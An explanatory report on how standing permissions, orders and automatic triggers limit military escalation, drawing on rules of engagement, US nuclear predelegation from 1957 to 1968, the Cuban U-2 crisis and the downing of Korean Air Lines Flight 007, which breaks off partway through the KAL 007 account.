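# Standing permissions and automatic triggers in limiting military escalation

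## Permissions, orders and triggers: the basic distinction

In military escalation, a confrontation grows as each side answers the other's use of force with more. Governments try to limit it partly by deciding in advance when their forces may shoot. Whoever makes that decision (the authorizer) writes down a set of conditions (the threshold), and a person or machine (the executor) later finds that they have been met. What happens next depends on the form of the decision. A standing permission lets a person use force but does not require it, while a standing order requires it. A trigger sets off the use of force once the conditions are found to hold, with no further decision by anyone.

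A rule for responding to a foreign military aircraft that crosses a border can be a permission, an order or a trigger. A permission allows a patrolling pilot to fire, while an order requires the pilot to fire. A trigger involves no pilot, because a missile battery fires automatically when its radar detects the crossing. If the aircraft has come to bomb something, it will probably be fired on under all three rules.

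Permissions, orders and triggers work differently when the conditions for action are met by mistake. Radar can misplace an aircraft that never left its own side, or the aircraft may really have crossed, but for a reason the authorizer did not have in mind. A pilot with a permission who notices this can turn away without breaking any rule. A pilot under an order can also turn away, but only by disobeying, and will have to answer for it. With a trigger, nobody is in a position to notice the mistake. A permission preserves discretion at execution, which is the executor's freedom to refrain, delay or do less after the conditions hold.

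The American standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and the Department of Defense (2023) released with heavy redactions, list factors to weigh before firing on an aircraft in self-defense. The aircraft may be civilian, hard to identify or in distress, or its crew may be lost. Its pilot may be a defector who needs safe passage, or a hijacker may have taken it over. None of this can be known just from an aircraft crossing a line. An engineer could write some of these factors into a trigger as exceptions, but the Joint Chiefs doubted that such a list could be complete, at least for hostile intent, the hardest judgment: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent."

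A pilot with discretion who catches half of all mistaken crossings halves the number of wrongful shots, but the same caution will also lead the pilot to hold fire on some genuine attackers. Whether discretion is worth allowing depends on how often crossings are mistaken, how good the pilot's own information is, and how much worse a wrongful shot would be than a failure to fire on an attacker.

### The logic of the three forms

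Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can state the difference compactly. The traditional scheme, as laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), defines the other notions in terms of obligation. O(fire) means "it is obligatory to fire", and O(not fire) means "it is obligatory not to fire". Firing is permissible when O(not fire) is false. It is optional when O(fire) and O(not fire) are both false, so that neither firing nor refraining is forbidden.

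The word "may" can mean that an act is permissible or that it is optional. Standard deontic logic assumes that obligations do not conflict, so whatever is obligatory is also permissible. In this sense, a pilot ordered to fire is also permitted to fire. To distinguish permissions from orders, this report uses "standing permission" only for optional acts, which a person is free to do or not do.

Triggers fall outside this scheme. Obligations can be violated, so from O(fire) nothing follows about whether anyone fires. Necessity works differently: if something is necessarily so, then it is so. A trigger resembles necessity, as far as engineering allows (a missile can still fail to launch). With T for "the conditions hold", the three forms are:

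- permission: if T, then neither O(fire) nor O(not fire);
- order: if T, then O(fire);
- trigger: if T, then fire.

This plain "if" is enough here, although conditional duties are harder to handle than it suggests, and logicians have built separate systems for them. The last line contains no O because nobody receives an instruction when a trigger fires. Any duty to be careful applied earlier, to the people who chose the conditions and switched the device on.

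### How military rules are worded

Rules of engagement are directives that tell armed forces when and how they may use force. Most of those used in real operations are secret, so published models are valuable. The fullest is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a menu of rules that four military lawyers and officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drew up for any country to use. Nearly every entry is a prohibition or a permission, with blanks for the details. For example, warning shots can be prohibited, permitted, or permitted near certain vessels. Under one rule for closed zones, force, up to and including deadly force, "is permitted" against specified units that enter without permission. A milder version covers only units that have entered and then failed to leave when warned. The closed-zone rule is the permissive form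 of the border example, and the menu has no version that requires the pilot to fire.

Their model checklist for attacking a target follows the same pattern. It lists questions about authority, military value and harm to civilians, several of which can lead to a flat instruction not to attack. The most permissive outcome is that attack is permitted, with a duty to keep watching and to reassess if circumstances change. Authority to use deadly force also includes authority to use any lesser degree of force, so a commander can do less than the maximum without asking anyone.

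A permission to fire does not guarantee that the person holding the weapon is free to refrain. Cole and colleagues keep missions and tasks out of the rules of engagement and leave them to operations orders. A pilot may therefore have permission to fire under one document and an order to destroy the same target under another. The permission itself only removes a prohibition. It leaves the pilot free to fire or hold fire only if no other order decides the matter, so one has to read both documents to know.

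Rules of engagement also need a default for actions they do not mention. Under the Sanremo Handbook, a commander must assume there is no authority for such actions, except in self-defense. The Joint Chiefs' standing rules for American forces abroad take the opposite approach. They are "permissive in nature", so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved its approval. For most military work inside the United States, however, the same instruction requires the Secretary of Defense's consent for weapons and tactics that the rules do not approve.

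American rules sound most like an order when they cover self-defense. Unit commanders have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The phrase is consistent, since an obligatory act is also permitted, but the obligation removes the freedom to refrain that a right alone would leave. Militaries around the world recognize unit self-defense, and Trumbull notes in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* that personnel learn of it as a right and even an obligation. But Cole and colleagues record that some countries treat it only as a right, and that some let higher authority limit it. Two commanders in the same multinational force could therefore face the same threat when only one of them is obliged to act.

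The American obligation may bind commanders less than its wording suggests. They must judge whether intent is hostile and whether an attack is imminent, using all the facts they have at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". They also choose the means, and should give a warning when time and circumstances permit. The obligation removes their discretion over whether to act once its conditions are met, but leaves them to judge whether those conditions are met. An order with a threshold as loose as "hostile intent" may therefore leave commanders nearly as much discretion as a permission would.

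An order with a sharp threshold leaves very little discretion, as Turkey's orders to its pilots on the Syrian border showed in 2015. Russian aircraft violated Turkish airspace on October 3 and 4; Russia admitted one brief entry and blamed the weather. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace*, officials then told the Russian ambassador that Turkish pilots had "standing orders to shoot down any military aircraft" approaching from Syria in violation of the border, whatever its nationality. Crisis Group quoted Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu as saying on October 5 that even a bird flying over the border would meet the appropriate response.

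On November 24 a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. One of the bomber's pilots died, and Russia responded with sanctions (The Moscow Times, *Did Erdogan Personally Authorize Shooting Down of Russian Jet*, 2019). The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace* describes the aircraft as one of unidentified nationality that had ignored repeated warnings, and the shooting as applying existing rules. The order applied to aircraft of any nationality, so a pilot did not need to identify whose aircraft it was before firing.

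President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the downing of the Russian Su-24 an "automatic reaction" under a standing order, according to Armradio's *Turkey will continue to treat airspace violators like Russia’s Su-24*, which cites a Russian news agency. It was not strictly automatic, because a pilot still had to fire and could have disobeyed. Davutoğlu later explained that he had given the order in a written directive on October 10 and that it concerned no specific plane, according to UNIAN's *Russian Su-24 downed upon order from ex-PM Davutoglu* (2016). Erdoğan's phrase is still partly apt, because the authorizer had decided about six weeks before the incident whether to shoot at a Russian aircraft over a border violation.

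### Consent, veto and silence

When a machine is set to act under certain conditions, a human can control the final step in two ways. Under consent, the machine waits until a human approves the act. Under veto, it goes ahead unless a human stops it in time. An organization can truthfully report in both cases that a human supervises the weapon, but if that person does not respond, the machine acts only under veto.

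| Arrangement | Once the conditions hold | If a person notices a mistake | If nobody acts or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A person may fire | Holds fire within the rules | No shot |
| Order | A person must fire | Holds fire only by disobeying | No shot, but a breach of duty |
| Trigger | The device fires | Has no say | Shot |
| Consent | The machine waits for a yes | Withholds the yes | No shot |
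| Veto | The machine prepares to fire | Can say no if time allows | Shot |

The last column matters most, because people fail to answer for ordinary reasons. They are looking at another screen, or the link is down, or they need forty seconds to make sense of a radar track and have only ten. In each of these cases, a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it has in effect fired on an automatic trigger. A weapon that needs consent would not fire, so an enemy who can jam the link can stop it from firing at all. A navy worried about missiles arriving in seconds may reasonably prefer the risk of firing without a human decision. For an escalatory action, meaning a use of force likely to bring a larger response from the other side, a failure to fire is usually easier to repair. This choice arose in practice with the automatic firing modes of Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003.

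Human chains of command have rough counterparts to both consent and veto. The Sanremo Handbook lets a senior commander retain a rule, which subordinates then cannot use until that commander gives specific positive approval, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. This is consent, though approval for a whole period starts to resemble a new standing permission. American practice is closer to a veto where certain measures belong to subordinate commanders "unless specifically withheld by higher authority". The resemblance is only partial, because a superior's silence leaves the subordinate with authority that a human being must still decide to use.

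### Why states decide in advance, and what a threshold limits

Judgment on the spot is useful, but authorizers often cannot wait and decide each case as it comes. The Joint Chiefs wrote their guidance on defending American citizens at sea for emergencies in which there is too little time to reach higher authority or communications are impaired. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, likewise explains that such rules in general carry national policy to commanders who may be unable to ask for it. Predelegation, which gives subordinates authority over a weapon before an emergency, extends this reasoning to nuclear arms, as in the American instructions of 1957 to 1968.

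The other reason is fear of overreaction. A commander who sees only one stretch of sea may do something that makes sense locally but that the other side reads as the start of an attack. The Army's lawyers therefore list, as one purpose of the rules, keeping American actions from forcing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. For example, in a sample message in the Joint Chiefs' instruction, two fictional allies of the United States, Purple and Yellow, are in a border conflict, and American forces must stay neutral and remain at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. The Sanremo menu has a more precise rule for low-level friction, which permits a unit to respond to an opponent's harassment of the force with harassment similar in extent and manner.

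Limits of this sort are ceilings. A threshold is a ceiling if it forbids force unless certain conditions hold, and a floor if it requires force whenever they hold. Where firing is otherwise forbidden, a standing permission sets only a ceiling. An order adds a floor by creating a duty to fire, though a person can still disobey. A trigger sets both, provided the device responds only to its stated conditions.

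A threshold that acts as a ceiling only has to exclude the situations in which force would never be right. Its conditions can be somewhat too broad, because an executor will distinguish a lost airliner from a bomber. A threshold that acts as a floor has to be right about every case it covers, including cases nobody thought of, because each drafting error causes a shot or at least creates a duty to fire. Automating a well-tried permission can therefore make it much more dangerous, even if its conditions stay the same.

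There is still a case for a floor, meaning a required minimum response. An executor who hesitates may lose the ship, and an opponent who expects hesitation may keep testing the limits. The Joint Chiefs were plainly worried about the first risk. They wanted rules written and commanders trained to avoid any hesitation over whether and how to use force. But in the same part of the instruction they told commanders that rules of engagement "can never substitute for their sound judgment", and they left it to training to resolve the tension.

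## US instructions for emergency nuclear use, 1957 to 1968

From 1948, American policy allowed only the president to decide to use a nuclear weapon. But in the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces, so a Soviet strike on Washington might have left nobody able to order a reply. President Dwight Eisenhower's solution was predelegation, which meant giving the forces permission in advance. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes the minutes of a February 1956 meeting at which Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a field commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack: "Does he not use every weapon at hand to defend himself and his forces?" That April, Eisenhower authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States.

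Over the next four years Eisenhower extended the permission to other kinds of attack, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept it in force. The documents stayed secret for decades. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, obtained many of them from 1998 onward, though censors had blacked out long passages. Most of the legible text grants permission, but by 1968 the instructions also contained something close to an automatic trigger.

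### Eisenhower's authorization and the instructions to commanders

On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower approved an "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" is military language for use). *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written the following year by James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, describes its terms. The authorization covered the defense of American territory against attack by air or sea, the defense of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authority could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The new powers would take effect only once the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and Eisenhower had approved them. That took until 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960.

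According to Wellerstein's (2020) summary in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a February 1957 draft let the commander judge whether there was time to ask the president. The commander could not use nuclear weapons in response to minor attacks or attacks on minor forces. Even in a major attack, the commander could use only weapons of the necessary size and number, only against necessary military targets, and then had to report to the president immediately.

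Eisenhower was uneasy about how far down the chain of command the authority might pass. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (William Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. In December 1958 Eisenhower objected to commanders passing the authority on, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. His position was stricter than the 1957 authorization, which had allowed for army commanders. In November 1959 he was still tightening the wording, for fear of "giving license" to use nuclear weapons.

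The recipients of this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which would carry out a strategic strike, and of the European and Atlantic commands. Versions of the instructions to these three survive in part, though they may be drafts that later texts replaced. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* contains the key phrase "you are authorized by the President to expend nuclear weapons". The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* calls the recipients "Authorizing Commanders". The title fits because the president permitted commanders to act but left them free to hold back, while crews would be under their commander's orders to fire.

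This permission applied only after a major attack. For forces abroad, according to the National Security Archive (2001), this meant an attack on "major" American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". Time and circumstances also had to be pressing enough to "clearly" rule out a decision by the president or a stand-in, and the commander could act only in "circumstances of grave necessity". The permission was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or with someone empowered to act in the president's place.

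The Strategic Air Command's instructions also required each commander to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Such a warning is useful only if whoever carries out the instructions can doubt the evidence.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* allowed the commander to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" if he had established that communications were impossible. He first had to use every possible means of communication, all prepared in advance, to find out whether an attack had happened. Eisenhower, by contrast, had insisted that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had struck the country. A loss of communications is weaker evidence than that, since a technical failure can also cause it. The instructions also required commanders to warn bomber crews that they might be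 recalled before reaching their targets, which left one late chance to correct a mistake.

Lay found other weaknesses in the definition of an attack. The August 1958 draft reserved the word for a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat", yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet or Chinese side. Lay asked whether it might instead belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also noted that if defense included striking attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, long-range weapons could make it equivalent to retaliation.

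The instructions left the most room for first use of nuclear weapons in Europe. Burr notes that they made no general distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves. NATO planned at the time for early nuclear use in any major war in central Europe.

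### Bundy's summary of 1964

Kennedy left the instructions unchanged. On March 26, 1964, Johnson approved an updated set, code-named Furtherance, which he understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. That September Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, publicly discussed predelegation, and Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that the president alone controlled nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought this inaccurate and advised Johnson to acknowledge that instructions existed for some very specialized contingencies. Johnson did not correct his statement. The next day Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, set out for Johnson the four situations the instructions covered.

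| Situation | What commanders could do | Did they have to try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Defend with nuclear weapons | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Defend with nuclear weapons, by naval and air action | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
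| Nuclear attack on the US that has taken place | Retaliate with a strategic attack | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Reply with nuclear weapons | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The duty to call the president was stricter when more civilians were at risk. A commander shooting at bombers could decide that there was no time to call, but one about to destroy Soviet cities had to keep trying to reach him. Bundy traced this difference to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces.

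Every row limits the force commanders could use without requiring them to use any. Bundy wrote of what commanders "could" do and of "authorized" retaliation. The third row offers less choice than it appears to, because Bundy mentioned only one form of retaliation, a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. A commander reading the summary would see that holding fire was allowed, but would find no mention of a smaller strike as an alternative.

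It was also somewhat unclear which officials could end the permission by answering the telephone. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) reproduces notes of a meeting on March 4, 1964, that give the order as president, vice president, then Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. Johnson had no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in the line of succession. A commander who could reach the Speaker but not McNamara might not have known whether the permission still applied.

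### The Furtherance revision

On October 14, 1968, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford recommended changes to the Furtherance instructions, which he described as a way to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Clifford said that under the existing instructions, "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China was ordered" if the United States came under attack.

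Clifford proposed three changes:

- The response could go to either country, "not both", and it could be limited, because an attack might be small or accidental.
- The response to a conventional attack would be conventional. The existing plan made it nuclear.
- Commanders would have two documents in place of one. The second, according to Burr, was a reference list of nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

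Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, told Johnson, "We think it is an essential change. This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that all the chiefs and commanders had been consulted, and recommended approval. The officers who would have carried out the old orders therefore supported replacing them. Johnson approved the new instructions the next day.

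Burr calls the earlier response "automatic" in one place and "nearly automatic" in another. The second is more accurate, since no machine would have launched anything. Clifford was describing an unusually rigid standing order that required a full strike on two countries. It would have applied when the president, the only person who could have changed it, was dead or missing. A commander who saw that China had done nothing would have had to disobey the order to spare it.

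Following such rigid instructions would have killed an enormous number of people. According to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020), the Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that using the full force under the first unified nuclear war plan would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Even if only the Soviet Union had attacked, nearly half of those deaths would have been in China. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had objected to the plan for this reason, calling it "unfair" to include China in an attack it had done nothing to invite. A later version let the president withhold strikes from particular countries, but the 1964 Furtherance instructions apparently contained no such exception for China. The 1961 figures indicate only the scale of the deaths, because it is uncertain how closely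 a "full nuclear response" in 1968 matched the earlier plan.

It is also unclear when the order to strike both countries began. Knight-Boyle dates it to 1957. Clifford spoke only of "the former orders", and Bundy's 1964 summary named only the Soviet Union and used the word "authorized". The instructions may have changed between 1964 and 1968, or one of the two men may have summarized them loosely. Both summaries could also be accurate if commanders had permission to retaliate but the only strike available to them was the full one. On any of these readings, the permission and the rigid order belonged to the same set of documents, and someone who read only one summary would not have guessed what the other said.

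### Choice over target and scale

A pilot with one aircraft to shoot at mainly decides whether to shoot. A commander with hundreds of nuclear weapons also has to decide whom to strike and how hard, and an instruction can specify each of these decisions separately or leave it to the commander.

A duty to respond does not imply a duty to respond fully. A commander who must respond can still choose between a limited and a full strike, as long as the orders neither require nor forbid a full response. The former orders, as Clifford described them, required a full response, and the revision removed that requirement. Clifford said that the response "could" go to either country and that the change "would permit" a limited one.

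Clifford did not say whether a commander could also decline to respond, so the revision may have kept the duty to strike back but let commanders choose the country and the size of the attack. Even that would have been a large change. If a single stray missile had destroyed an American base while the president was out of contact, the old orders would have required a strike on two countries with a combined population of more than 800 million. Under the new orders, a commander could have responded with a much smaller attack, or at least had time to learn more before making a larger one.

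Parts of the revision instead restricted commanders. They now had to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces, and "not both", read literally, limited them to striking one country. What would happen if both had attacked is not explained. Johnson's advisers were giving commanders more freedom to limit a response and less to expand it, which is sensible when the main fear is escalation.

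### The hair-trigger objection

In a 1998 article, the political scientist Peter Roman called Eisenhower's instructions "Ike's Hair Trigger" and asked why civilian leaders had willingly given up control and accepted greater danger. On this view, the wording of the instructions matters less than the fact that generals could start a nuclear war without the president.

People inside the government had the same worry. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes Bundy's January 1961 warning to Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later, McNamara worried that a commander could mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and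 concluded that only the president should decide on a response. He still recommended the updated instructions to Johnson in March 1964.

These warnings concern mistaken use more than unauthorized use. If a commander misreads an accident and retaliates under the instructions, the strike is authorized, and a lock that opens only for authorized people would not prevent it. Predelegation adds this danger, because without it no commander has the authority to retaliate without a new order. It can also make unauthorized use easier, since commanders must be able to fire without a new order from Washington, and each additional person with access adds to the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, told reporters during the Carter presidency that officers as junior as major had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack, according to NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack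 authority'*. This is one man's account and goes far beyond what the released texts allow, but it describes the kind of spread of authority that Eisenhower had tried to prevent.

Burr, in a 1998 commentary for the National Security Archive, took a more favorable view of the instructions. They barred commanders from attacking Soviet territory merely because Soviet forces had attacked American forces abroad, and a clash over Berlin was then one of the most likely ways for a war to start. Eisenhower's question about the commander and the radar supports this argument. If a commander under attack will use every available weapon anyway, written instructions may do more to restrain him than to expand what he does. Forces could also be physically able to fire without having permission. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997 the United States had not completely removed the ability of missile submarine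 crews to launch after losing contact with the national leadership.

Whether predelegation raised the overall risk depends on what would have replaced it. It added a way for nuclear war to begin by mistake if the alternative was commanders who would always wait for the president, but it may have removed some if the alternative was armed commanders improvising under fire. Having no predelegation also carried a risk, because an enemy who could prevent retaliation by destroying one city would have had a reason to try. The Soviet Union later built its Perimeter system to address the same problem. No commander is known to have used the authority, so there is no record of errors from which to estimate the risk.

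Roman's objection is strongest against retaliation and the defense of forces abroad, where a mistake could start a general war. Air defense involved thousands of nuclear weapons and gave commanders the most freedom to act without contacting anyone, although it looks safer because the targets were military. The 1968 revision did not meet the objection, since predelegation continued. It did reduce the likely damage from a mistake, because a commander who wrongly believed that the United States was under attack no longer had an order to destroy two other countries.

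### What is still secret

In 2012, Burr published the notes of the 1968 meeting, nine years after the first request for their release. Tom Johnson, the White House aide who took the notes, had recorded the three changes in full. The State Department's official edition, Johnson's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), omits the eight lines that described them, just before Rostow's remark that "this was dangerous."

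The instructions are harder to obtain than the summaries. Censors removed most of the 1964 text, and most of the 1968 text is still classified. Parts of the 1959–60 instructions are also secret, apparently because the Defense Department considered them relevant to current war plans. Without the full texts, there is no way to tell whether commanders between 1964 and 1968 could lawfully have declined to retaliate, what Johnson's advisers meant by a "limited response", or what would have justified one. The Nixon administration inherited the revised instructions, and it is unclear from the released papers whether it changed them.

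Knight-Boyle writes that the United States eventually ended predelegation altogether. The last formal case appears to have been the North American air defense commander's authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons, which ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made the permission less necessary. Burr, however, wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether some form of predelegation survived.

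## Two standing rules under pressure: Cuba in 1962 and Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983

No emergency is known to have tested the American nuclear instructions, but events tested two other Cold War rules. In October 1962 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. President Kennedy had approved a plan to retaliate if this happened, but he did not carry it out. In September 1983 Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet, strayed into Soviet airspace. Officers on the ground asked whether it might be civilian, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

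### The reprisal plan for Cuba

The United States was using U-2s to photograph the nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. The Soviets had also brought in surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) that could reach the planes. On the morning of October 23, Kennedy and the ExComm, the advisers who managed the crisis with him, agreed on what to do if a SAM hit a U-2.

According to Bundy's official record, the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), news of an incident would go to the president through military channels. If the incident clearly resulted from hostile action, the advisers expected to recommend "immediate retaliation upon the most likely surface-to-air site involved". Kennedy delegated the decision to McNamara, the secretary of defense, for cases in which the president was unavailable and the evidence of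 "hostile Cuban action" was very clear. If attacks continued after a single reprisal, the group expected to act against the surface-to-air missiles in Cuba generally, but it made no firm decision. The CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting of Executive Committee of the NSC* (1962) adds that eight attack aircraft stood ready to destroy a site, and that the president would make a "prompt decision".

The plan was neither an order nor a trigger, because the aircraft would wait for Kennedy's consent. McNamara had a standing permission to act only if Kennedy was out of reach. American officials believed that Soviet crews operated the SAMs, so a missile from one of them would be a hostile Soviet action, which the permission, read literally, did not cover. Kennedy was available when the time came, so nobody had to decide whether McNamara could respond.

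### Kennedy holds the strike

Of eight low-flying reconnaissance planes sent out on Saturday, October 27, two turned back with mechanical faults, two got through safely and four came under anti-aircraft fire. A U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson failed to return that day. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, published 25 years later in the journal *International Security*, show that the White House learned late in the afternoon that the U-2 was down near a SAM site at Banes in eastern Cuba and that its pilot was dead.

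Kennedy at first leaned toward striking back and suggested doing so without saying anything in public. McNamara wanted to destroy the site at dawn. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to retaliate and to warn that another shot would bring a much heavier attack. According to History News Network, Taylor told Kennedy that he had agreed several days earlier to immediate retaliation. But Taylor had misremembered the plan, which the minutes of October 23, four days earlier, record only as an expected recommendation to strike that Kennedy would then accept or reject.

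By the end of the evening Kennedy had decided to wait. Destroying one site would leave the next pilot exposed to all the others. He was also not yet certain that a missile had hit the plane, and he wanted to know whether Havana said so. When Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, asked about the site that had shot it down, Kennedy replied, "We don't know if it did yet, Doug." He had also just approved an offer to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and had asked U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, to find out whether the Soviets would stop work on their missile bases. He wanted to "keep tomorrow clean" while he waited for answers. If there was more firing on Sunday and no satisfactory reply, he preferred to attack all the SAM sites on Monday rather than "half do it".

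Kennedy was also thinking about a wider war. Earlier that day he had said that an American attack on Cuba might lead the Soviets to move against Turkey or Berlin. While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara worked through how the fighting could spread. If American planes returned fire every day, the United States would soon have to attack Cuba in force, and that would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviets would then probably strike the American missiles in Turkey. NATO would then have to respond, at least against Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea, a step McNamara called "damned dangerous".

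The official records give less of the reasoning. Both the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) and Bundy (1962), in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, record a decision to put off choosing a response until after the next day's flights and the replies from U Thant and Khrushchev. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that Kennedy set a new rule at nine that evening. If someone fired on the reconnaissance planes on Sunday, and if he knew the results of U Thant's talks, aircraft should destroy "the SAM sites". The new condition about the talks made a reprisal harder to start, but Kennedy had also extended the reprisal from one site to all of them.

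Some of his most aggressive generals also opposed the small strike. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* records Taylor asking the other chiefs whether to destroy a SAM site. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said no, because it would invite retaliation and "we have little to gain and a lot to lose". Wheeler, who then headed the Army, feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles. Taylor answered that they had all recommended retaliation on October 23, though according to a note in the document he misremembered. But that same afternoon LeMay and Wheeler had favored a full-scale air attack on Cuba by Monday at the latest, followed by an invasion. A reprisal against one site would have given the Soviets a reason to retaliate while leaving their nuclear missiles intact.

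On Sunday, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy never ordered the strike he had postponed. In December, the Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported that one ExComm member called the day "Sunny Sunday", following "Black Saturday".

### Flight 007: from radar track to missile

The Korean airliner left Anchorage for Seoul with its autopilot following a compass heading instead of the navigation system, and its crew did not notice as it drifted hundreds of miles off course. The main official account of what the Soviets did next is the *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. Russia had just given ICAO recordings from the Soviet command posts.

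An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been circling off the Kamchatka Peninsula when the airliner came into radar range nearby. Soviet radar plotters labeled the new track 6065 and coded it as one unidentified aircraft. Its movements and the RC-135's pattern of radio transmissions resembled those of earlier intrusions, so the air defense command assumed it was an RC-135, according to ICAO. At least four fighters took off from Kamchatka and failed to intercept it. Commanders on Sakhalin Island, farther along the airliner's path, then heard that an RC-135 was coming, though the identification was provisional. On Sakhalin the track was recoded as a military aircraft before any pilot had seen it.

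At 5:53 a.m. on September 1, Sakhalin time, ground controllers received an order to treat the aircraft as a combat target and destroy it if it violated the border. At 6:08 Major Gennadiy Osipovich, in an Su-15 fighter, reported that he could see it but could not identify its type in the dark. Someone suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135, although a Boeing 747 also has four engines. A minute later an order came to destroy the target at once. ICAO found that officers had misgivings about firing over the high seas. The order was immediately corrected, and the controller was to wait until the aircraft crossed the border.

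Officers on the recordings also questioned what the aircraft was. *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993) quotes Captain Solodkov, a combat-control officer at the fighters' base, who found the whole thing suspicious and asked whether the plane could be "one of ours". At about 6:14 General Kornukov, the commander on Sakhalin, spoke to General Kamenski, who led the Far Eastern Air Force. Kamenski said that they had to find out, because "maybe it is some civilian craft". "What civilian?" Kornukov replied, saying that it had flown over Kamchatka and come in from the ocean without identifying itself. He said he was ordering an attack if it crossed the border, and Kamenski did not overrule him.

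The airliner crossed the border at about 6:16. A minute later Lieutenant Colonel Maistrenko, at the combat-control center, said that it might be a passenger plane. He then confirmed the order, reasoning that a plane without lights could not be one. But its lights were on, and Osipovich had mentioned them at 6:10, according to *The 007-Kill* (2003), a merged transcript of the cockpit and Soviet military recordings by the aviation history group ACIG. Osipovich reported the lights again at 6:18.

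In response to this second report, Kornukov told Osipovich to approach the aircraft, rock his wings and force it to land. Osipovich flashed his lights and fired more than 200 cannon rounds as a warning, but the airliner's crew noticed nothing. He did not try to radio the airliner. In interviews summarized by ICAO, he said that changing frequency would have cut him off from his own controllers.

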